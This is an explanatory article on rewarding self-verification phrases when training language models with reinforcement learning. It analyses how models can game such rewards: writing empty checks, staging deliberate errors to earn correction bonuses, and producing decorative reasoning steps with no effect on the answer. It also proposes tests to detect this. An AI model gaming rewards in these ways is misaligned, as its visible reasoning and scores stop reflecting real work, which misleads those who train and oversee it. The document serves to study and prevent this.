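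From these results he worked out how accurate the placement of doubt must be. If *g* is the gain from doubting a mistaken step and *l* the loss from doubting a correct one, doubt helps on average only when the share of doubted steps that are mistaken exceeds

*l* / (*g* + *l*).

For Llama, *g* was 10.2 points and *l* was 13.0, so at least 56% of the doubted steps would have to be wrong. The threshold was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. If only 10% of the steps that Llama doubted were wrong, its accuracy on such problems would fall by about 11 points on average.

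These figures apply to confidence ratings, and a phrase such as "let me verify" may be milder than a rating of 10%. They still point to a weakness in the case for keyword rewards, because the bonus is the same wherever the phrase appears, and only the outcome reward gives the model a reason to put it where it helps.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

Inserting cue words can change what a model does, but this doesn't show whether the checks a model writes on its own influence its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes the True-Thinking Score, which measures the influence of a single reasoning step by changing the numbers in the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

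A model's solution to 17 × 24 might end with the step "Let me verify. 408 / 24 = 17." Altering the numbers in the earlier steps, in this last step, in both, or in neither gives four versions of the text. One then measures how likely the model is to give its original answer, 408, if it has to answer right after each version.

Write *p* for this probability, with a first subscript for the earlier steps and a second for the step in question, where 1 means intact and 0 means altered. The score is

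½ × (|*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀| + |*p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀|).

The first difference is the step's effect when the earlier reasoning is sound, and the second is its effect when the earlier reasoning contains wrong numbers. The second is needed because a step can matter without being essential. If the earlier steps already lead to 408, altering the last one may not change the answer, but that step might still correct the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong.

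Suppose the probability of answering 408 is 0.98 with everything intact and 0.96 with only the verification altered. With the earlier steps altered, it is 0.40 if the verification is intact and 0.06 if it isn't. Altering the verification therefore lowers the probability by 0.02 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, and the score is the average, 0.18. A score near zero marks a "decorative" step, which looks like reasoning but has almost no influence on the answer.

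When Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, worked on MATH problems, more than 30% of the steps it wrote had almost no effect on its answers by this measure. These included some self-verification steps, so a capable model can write out a check and give nearly the same answer whatever numbers the check contains.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a check was empty. When the model is already confident in a right answer, a sound check has little to change. The altered versions only partly test how the model would respond if the check found a problem, because the change may not look like a discovered error. For instance, if an altered version replaces "408 / 24 = 17" with "408 / 24 = 19", the model may sensibly ignore the false equation and keep its answer.

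A high score doesn't prove that a check was real either. "Let me verify. Yes, 408 is correct" repeats the answer without calculating anything. If the earlier steps are changed to point to 428, the model might copy 408 from this sentence, which would make the empty check appear influential. The score is better for finding text that the model ignores than for recognising checks.

### Telling a learned check from a learned phrase

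Suppose a keyword reward has made "let me verify" common and accuracy has risen slightly. Four tests would help show whether the model has learned to check its work. Each is most useful when researchers run it on the same model before and after training.

The most direct test is to plant an error in a correct partial solution, for example by changing 408 to 418, and count how often the model finds and repairs it as it continues. The test also needs unaltered solutions as a control, since a model that revises too readily would catch many planted errors but also spoil many right answers, as Llama did when Theron lowered its confidence. The test doesn't need to be large. With 200 planted errors for each version of the model, a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 40% would be about two standard errors.

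*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* used planted errors in this way. Theron's experiment was similar, but it used errors the models had made themselves. Neither studied models trained with a keyword reward. *REA-RL* did train a model on reflective words, but it doesn't report a test with planted errors.

Researchers can also test this by preventing the model from producing "let me verify", or replacing it with "I'll go over that again", and seeing whether the model still recomputes. If it does, it has learned something more general than the phrase. If it doesn't, the phrase may have been followed by empty checks all along, or it may have become a trigger that real checks depend on, like "Okay" in Olmo. Reading the text after the original phrase would show which explanation is right.

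*REA-RL* came close to this test by cutting everything its trained model wrote after first stating an answer, but this cut removed real checks, empty checks and repetition together. Deleting only the cue words would have been more informative.

Researchers can also score the model's answers with a second detector that wasn't used in training. It should detect the target behaviour, such as an independent calculation whose result the model compares with its earlier one. If the keyword reward rises and this second score doesn't, the model has learned to write the phrase without doing the check. A longer list of phrases would be a poor second detector because it would share the first one's weakness.

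Yao and colleagues used a larger model to judge responses from models trained on refusal phrases, and found many needless refusals. *REA-RL* has no comparable second score for words that signal checking.

The remaining test is a second training run that rewards a neutral phrase, such as "in other words", with the same bonus and training questions. The neutral phrase should be as long as the checking phrase and equally common in the model's answers before training. If accuracy and the share of planted errors the model catches rise equally in both runs, the meaning of the checking phrase wasn't responsible. The gain might instead come from longer answers or from the outcome reward. Both runs would need to be repeated several times, because results vary a good deal from run to run.

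Prime Intellect's experiments with "silver" and other planted words show how a neutral word spreads, but they include no matching run with a checking phrase for comparison and no test of reasoning. *REA-RL* rewards reflective words but has no neutral control.

| Test | Expected result if the model learned to check | Expected result if it learned only the phrase | Reported for models trained with keyword rewards |
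|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an error | Catches more errors, with few new false alarms | Catch rate stays the same | Not in *REA-RL* |
| Delete or reword the cue | Recomputation usually continues | Little recomputation with or without the cue | Partly, in *REA-RL*, which removed all text after the first answer |
| Use a separate detector | Both scores rise | Only the keyword score rises | For refusals, by Yao and colleagues; not for checks in *REA-RL* |
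| Reward a neutral phrase in a second run | The checking phrase brings a larger improvement | Both phrases have similar effects | Only the neutral half, by Prime Intellect |

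## Which reward designs are harder to game?

Planting errors or deleting cues can show what a model has learned, but only after the training run. Designers have also tried to prevent gaming by changing what they reward. Some reward the phrase only when the answer is right, or only when the check changes the answer. Others reward accurate verdicts on finished solutions, ask another model to judge the reflection, or drop the behavioural reward.

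### The same answers under three rewards

Suppose a model gives a first answer to 17 × 24, writes "let me verify" and then gives a final answer. Each reward in the table gives 1 point for a right final answer, but they treat the phrase differently:

- The additive reward adds 0.1 whenever the phrase appears.
- The gated reward adds 0.1 only if the final answer is right.
- The effect-based reward adds 0.1 if the answer changes from wrong to right and subtracts 0.1 if it changes from right to wrong. If the phrase appears but the answer stays right or stays wrong, it subtracts 0.05.

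| Response | Additive | Gated | Effect-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no phrase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, real check | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Right answer, empty check | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer with the phrase, not corrected | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Staged error, then fixed | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

When the first answer is already right, none of these rewards distinguishes a real check from an empty one. The effect-based reward penalizes an empty check, but it equally penalizes a careful recomputation that confirms the answer of 408.

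The effect-based reward also gives the model a reason to stage mistakes. A model that knows the answer is 408 earns 0.1 more by writing 418 first and correcting it. With the other two rewards, a staged error earns no more than an empty check, which is easier to write and less risky. A model that fixes a genuine error also earns 1.10 in every column, so staged errors can't be identified from the score.

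### Correctness gates

With a correctness gate, the phrase adds reward only when the answer is right. In GRPO, the phrase therefore has no influence in groups whose answers are all wrong, because every rollout scores 0. In a group of eight with four right answers, where the phrase appears in two right and two wrong answers, it raises a right answer's advantage by 0.19 and has no effect on a wrong answer's advantage.

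When every answer in a group is correct, the gate has no effect, and the phrase keeps the outsized influence described earlier. The gate therefore offers less protection later in training, when there are more groups in which every answer is correct. It also leaves the phrase with the most influence on questions the model already answers reliably, where checking is least useful.

A gate does reduce how much accuracy the model would give up for the phrase. If accuracy without the phrase is *p*, always writing it pays under the gated reward as long as accuracy falls by less than

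*p* × 0.1 / 1.1.

For a model that is right half the time, the limit is a loss of about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 10 under the additive reward. At 90% accuracy, it is about 8 points. An empty check probably lowers accuracy by much less than that, so it would still increase the model's average reward.

Gates have had mixed results with other behavioural rewards. They helped Verma's search agent and the length reward in the GDPO experiments, but Ahmadi and colleagues' gated bonus for very short reasoning still ruined accuracy.

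Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, provide a clearer comparison. Their models reason in rounds and end each round except the last with a summary, which replaces the earlier reasoning in the next round. To encourage the models to finish sooner, the researchers used the reward

correctness × (1 − ((*n* − 1)/φ)²),

where correctness is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of rounds and φ is the maximum allowed. If φ is 5, a right answer earns 1 after one round and 0.84 after three, while a wrong answer always earns 0.

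Yan and colleagues write that this gate prevents the model from learning to stop early at the expense of accuracy. Yet their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks with the gated reward and 53.4% when they rewarded only correctness. On AIME 2024, the scores were 44.0% and 50.9%. The gated model used far fewer tokens, which may justify the lower accuracy, but the gate didn't eliminate the trade-off. A right answer still earns more reward in one round than in three, and a model that learns to be brief on easy questions may also be brief on hard ones.

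### Rewarding checks that change the answer

*M3-AD* (2026) uses an effect-based reward to train models that inspect images of industrial products for defects. The model reasons towards a verdict of "normal" or "defective", may add a reflection in its own tags, and then gives a final verdict. The reflection earns

- 1 point for turning a wrong verdict into a right one;
- −1 point for turning a right verdict into a wrong one;
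- −0.5 points for leaving the verdict right or leaving it wrong.

An empty reflection therefore loses half a point. This penalty is meant to teach the model to reflect only when its first verdict is unreliable, but it can also discourage useful checks. Suppose a right final verdict gets 1 point, the two rewards have equal weight, and an answer without a reflection has no reflection reward (a case the published formula doesn't cover). If reflection never turns a right verdict into a wrong one, it raises the average total reward only when more than one in five reflections fixes an error.

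Only about 11% of the rechecks that an expert labelled for Long and colleagues corrected an error. At that rate, a model trained with this reward would get more reward by not checking at all than by checking everything, even though some of its checks would raise accuracy. Checking increases the reward only if the model can tell fairly well when it is likely to be wrong.

Staging a mistake is especially easy here because there are only two verdicts. The model can first state the opposite of the verdict it would otherwise give, then switch. If its final verdicts are right 80% of the time, earning +1 when right and −1 when wrong, its average reflection reward is +0.6. A model that reflects and keeps its first verdict gets −0.5 every time.

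Two other parts of the training may limit this. A KL penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version that learned from examples, and a consistency reward discourages describing defects in normal products. The consistency reward would make it harder to stage a false "defective" verdict, but not a false "normal" one. Comparing the model's first-answer accuracy with that of a model trained without the reflection reward, as in Abbasloo and Cheng's experiment, would help reveal staging.

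Learning from examples raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 75.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 66.6% to 77.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning then added 3 to 5 points, bringing the full method to 80.3% and 80.6%. It rewarded accuracy and consistency as well as reflection, so these added points don't measure the effect of the reflection reward alone.

*SRPO* avoids the incentive to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them by also rewarding a right first answer. Its models, which answer questions about images, write a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. A right first solution earns 0.5. The reflection earns 0.5 if it corrects a wrong answer, 0.25 if it keeps a right one, 0 if it fails to correct a wrong one, and −0.25 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

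These values combine into a simpler rule:

0.25 × (first answer right) + 0.5 × (second answer right),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Two right answers earn 0.75, while a staged error followed by a correction earns 0.5. Staging therefore costs 0.25, although the reflection term alone pays more for a correction than for keeping a right answer.

The rule also makes this part of the reward, in effect, an outcome reward for two answers. The reflection affects the reward only through the second answer, so if the first answer is right, "Yes, 408 is correct" earns as much as a full recomputation. *SRPO* presents its reward as discouraging empty reflections, but the reward does so only when a real check would have changed the result.

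Two other terms reward form. The model earns 0.25 for putting a reflection inside the right tags, whatever the reflection contains, so the tags work like a rewarded keyword. The model also earns more as the length of the whole response approaches a target. This discourages very long reflections, but a short response could earn more by adding filler.

The paper reports higher accuracy than standard GRPO on several benchmarks. Its method also included fine-tuning on 10,000 examples in which a stronger model wrote the reflections. About 70% of the first answers in those examples were wrong, so the models had many corrections to imitate before the reward had any effect.

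### Rewarding a keyword and a rise in likelihood

Gates and effect-based rewards need a way to decide whether an answer is right, which tasks such as creative writing don't have. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead measured the likelihood the model assigned to a reference response, a sample of good writing for the same prompt. They split the model's reasoning into steps and recalculated this likelihood after each one.

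A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a cue such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and the reference response becomes more likely. The reward for *k* productive reflections is

tanh(*k*/τ),

where τ controls how quickly the reward levels off. If τ is 2, one productive reflection earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96. The curve removes most of the incentive to keep adding reflections.

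The researchers combined this with a second reward, based on how likely the reference becomes after the model's full reasoning and response. Each rollout's score is the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats.

If the reward also requires the reference to become more likely, a cue no longer earns it every time it appears. But the rule doesn't test whether reconsidering caused the rise. A step that develops the text sensibly will often make the reference more likely anyway, so the model could begin it with "but" and collect the reward.

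The reward doesn't depend on the size of the rise in likelihood either. Jiang and colleagues designed it this way to prevent the model from exploiting random fluctuations. One large jump can't earn a large reward, but a tiny accidental rise earns the full reward, so a step with no useful content could earn it about half the time.

A model could also raise its reward by staging mistakes, because this part of the reward doesn't penalize a fall in likelihood. Suppose the reference's log-likelihood is −100. The model writes a bad idea, which lowers it to −110, then writes "Wait, that doesn't fit" and abandons the idea, which brings it back to −100. The model has made no progress but gets credit for a productive reflection. If the likelihood after the full response is also unchanged, its score on the second reward stays the same.

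The potential-based shaping described earlier could fix this. If the reward added up every change in the log-likelihood, including the falls, the detour would earn −10 + 10 = 0. Staging a mistake would earn nothing because the total would depend only on the likelihood at the beginning and end. However, the sum would have to include steps without a cue, or the model could put the fall in one of those steps to avoid the penalty. With every step counted, the keyword would no longer affect the reward.

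The experiments suggest that the reflection reward needs to be paired with the second reward. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on three writing tests graded by language models.

| Training | HelloBench, guided writing | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Reflection reward only | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Likelihood ranking only | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
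| Both rewards | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

With the reflection reward alone, the Creative Writing score fell below its starting point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the process may encourage superficial overthinking. Adding the reflection reward to the likelihood ranking raised the HelloBench score by about 2 points on its original scale, similar to the gains of 1.0 and 1.6 points on the other tests. The reported HelloBench gain is about 8 points because the researchers multiplied those scores by four.

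Neither comparison shows whether requiring a keyword was useful. Testing that would take another run that rewarded rises in likelihood in any step, with or without a keyword. The researchers argue that without the requirement, a rise could come from ordinary writing instead of reflection. But the same could happen with the requirement if a model had learned to write "but" everywhere, because its ordinary writing would also contain the keyword.

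### Training a model to judge its own solutions

RISE, the method in *Trust, But Verify*, treats checking as a separate task with its own right answer. The model first solves a mathematics problem, and a program scores the solution: 1 for a right answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for no boxed answer. RISE then gives the model a new prompt containing the problem, the solution and the scoring rules, and asks it to critique the solution and predict its score. The model earns a reward if its prediction matches the program's score.

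A phrase such as "let me verify" gets no reward in this task unless the verdict is right. If the solution ends in the wrong answer 418, "Yes, this is correct" receives a low reward. A model also wouldn't gain by making errors on purpose. Those errors might be easier to judge, but only the rollout that contains the verdict is rewarded for it, and the rollout with the wrong solution loses its outcome reward.

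The remaining exploit is to write an empty critique and guess whichever verdict is usually right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with and without the verification task, and the table gives their averages over five benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the published solving accuracies, shows the score a verifier could get by giving the same verdict for every solution in a benchmark.

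| Model size | Solving accuracy, without → with RISE | Verification accuracy, without → with RISE | Best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | About 77% |
| 3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | About 72% |
| 7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | About 69% |

Verification accuracy rose by 23 to 48 percentage points, but on average the trained models did little better than giving every solution the same verdict. On AIME 2024, the smallest model solved 2.9% of problems, so marking every solution wrong would have been correct about 97% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the model's own verdicts. The last column slightly overstates the accuracy of a fixed verdict if some wrong solutions had no boxed answer, because those solutions must be given a different score.

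The models learned to judge their own solutions better than guessing would. On MATH500, the smallest model solved 54.6% of problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.8% and judged 83.8% correctly. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would remove the benefit of always giving the same verdict and give a clearer measure of this skill.

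Better verification improved solving by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's current solutions with ones collected earlier from a different model. The trained model was then much worse at judging its own solutions but solved problems about as well. Its ability to judge finished solutions apparently had little effect on how it solved problems.

The verdicts are still useful for voting among solutions. The researchers sampled eight solutions per problem and weighted each one's vote by the model's own verdict. The 7-billion-parameter RISE model scored 49.8%, compared with 48.3% for the model trained without verification.

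RISE also made explicit checking phrases slightly more common in the models' solutions, by about one percentage point in the two larger models. Solutions containing these phrases became 1.7 to 6.5 points more accurate, but the phrases may have appeared on a different set of problems.

In one example, a model's check contained real calculations but tested the wrong condition. The problem asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model trained without RISE answered 222 and verified that it was even and that its digits added up to a multiple of 3. The calculations were correct, but they only showed that 222 is divisible by 6, not 30. The RISE model answered 2220 and also checked that it ended in 0. A detector that looked for calculations after "let's verify" would have accepted both checks.

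Learning to verify can help more when a model is very small. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku. Teaching the smallest model to label its steps right or wrong raised its accuracy on harder multiplication problems from 2.0% to 52.7%, even when it didn't use the labels while solving. The largest model gained nothing on the same problems. The researchers think learning the labels improves the model's internal representation of the task.

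### Asking another model to judge the reflection

A language model judge that reads the whole response can, in principle, tell whether the response recomputes an answer or only says "Yes, 408 is correct". *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang et al.) gives its judge five principles for assessing a reflection. The reflection should be truthful about whether the earlier step was right, identify the exact error, propose a valid correction or next step, check the work rigorously, and reduce uncertainty instead of repeating what came before.

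The scoring instructions divide the 0–10 scale into bands:

- 0–2 for calling a right step wrong or confirming a wrong one;
- 3–5 for a superficial reflection, such as "let me check" followed by the same faulty logic;
- 6–8 for finding and fixing an error;
- 9–10 for an unusually valuable reflection, such as verifying the answer by a different method.

Under this scale, an empty check that confirms a right answer would probably get 3–5, and checking 408 by a different method could get 9 or 10. This is an advantage over the simpler rewards, which score both checks the same. But a model that repeats its multiplication and confirms 408 doesn't clearly fit any band. If it instead writes 418 and then corrects it, it qualifies for 6–8. The judge can confirm that the error was real, but it can't reliably tell whether the model made it on purpose.

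The reward also depends on the judge's mathematical ability. The judge receives the question and the response but no reference answer, so it must check each step itself. On a hard problem, it could accept a confident confirmation of a wrong answer. Training would then reinforce whatever made the confirmation convincing, possibly its style.

Models have exploited similar scorers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, for example, the critic models learned to repeat their points. Telling the judge to penalise superficial reflection helps only if it can detect the kinds of superficial reflection that training produces.

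Wang and colleagues first had models learn from their own successful critiques, then used the judge in reinforcement learning. This second stage raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 50.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 61.7% to 65.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

In the paper's comparison of rewards, the judge seemed to work best alongside an outcome reward. On AIME 2024, the smaller model levelled off at about 42–44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. That peak probably overstates the benefit. The model trained with both rewards scored only 44.2% on the same test in the paper's main results, and the highest point of a fluctuating curve is partly luck on such a small test.

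Another test measured correction more directly. A separate Qwen model answered the 30 AIME problems and got seven right. The 7-billion-parameter model then critiqued those answers and gave its own.

| Critic | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 |
| After learning from its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 |
| After reinforcement learning with the judge | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 |

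Training seems to have changed how the model responded to a flawed solution, beyond making it better at mathematics. The untrained model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024 when working alone but fixed only one answer as a critic. The trained critic scored 63.1% alone, so it could still have fixed some answers just by solving the problems again. The test used another model's finished answers, so it doesn't show how well the critic checks its own reasoning as it writes.

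Wang and colleagues warn that a trained model may become too cautious and try to correct valid reasoning. An outcome reward discourages this only when the unnecessary correction makes the final answer wrong.

### Rewarding only the right answer

The simplest way to prevent a model from gaming a behavioural reward is to reward only outcomes. An outcome reward gives no bonus for an empty check or a staged mistake, but it may still teach a model to check less or to check badly.

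Yu and colleagues studied this with their small models, which use labels instead of words. The model can mark each step right or wrong, and it discards and retries any step it marks wrong. In one experiment, a multiplication model with 4 million parameters could also skip the check. GRPO rewarded it only for the right final answer.

To control the quality of the checks, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with those of an expert program and added errors. They varied the false-negative rate (the share of correct steps wrongly rejected) between two runs, while the check wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect steps in both. With a false-negative rate of 10%, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps by the end of training. With a rate of 40%, it had stopped checking entirely.

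The outcome reward encouraged checking when the checks were good and eliminated it when they were poor, whereas a keyword reward would have given credit for the check in both cases.

However, the eliminated checks may still have been useful. Yu and colleagues prove for a simplified task that checking improves accuracy if the two error rates add up to less than 1 and the model can retry without limit. Here they added up to 0.5. If a problem needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem 11% of the time without checks. With unlimited retries, the better check raises this to 76% and the worse one to 66%.

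The drawback of the worse check is that a successful solution takes about 20 attempted steps on average, compared with 13.5 with the better check. Training limits the length of a solution, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the model avoids checks that reject too many correct steps. An outcome reward may therefore eliminate a check that would have helped if solutions could be longer.

The researchers also found that training for right answers made the models' own checks more lenient. One 4-million-parameter model solved 62.2% of the harder multiplication problems before GRPO and 77.0% afterwards. The share of correct steps that its checks wrongly rejected fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but the share of incorrect steps they accepted rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Accuracy improved partly because the model made fewer mistakes in the first place.

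These checks had become more like empty checks even though the models weren't rewarded for checking. Removing a keyword reward therefore removes only one cause of empty checks. The models are thousands of times smaller than those in most of the other experiments and don't use natural language, so larger models may behave differently.

When a task already depends on a feature, it seems safer not to reward that feature separately. Yan and colleagues needed their models to write summaries in a particular format so that a program could extract each one to start the next round. They first taught the format with worked examples. During reinforcement learning, they gave no separate reward for the format, but a rollout ended if the model failed to produce a valid summary or conclusion.

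A model that breaks the format before reaching an answer loses the outcome reward. When correctness was the only reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.5% to 50.9%, so it evidently kept to the format well enough to benefit.

"Let me verify" doesn't have this kind of role, because a model can finish a solution without it. An outcome reward will preserve the phrase only if it helps the model reach correct answers or does too little harm for training to remove it. Training did remove "wait" in Kou and colleagues' experiment.
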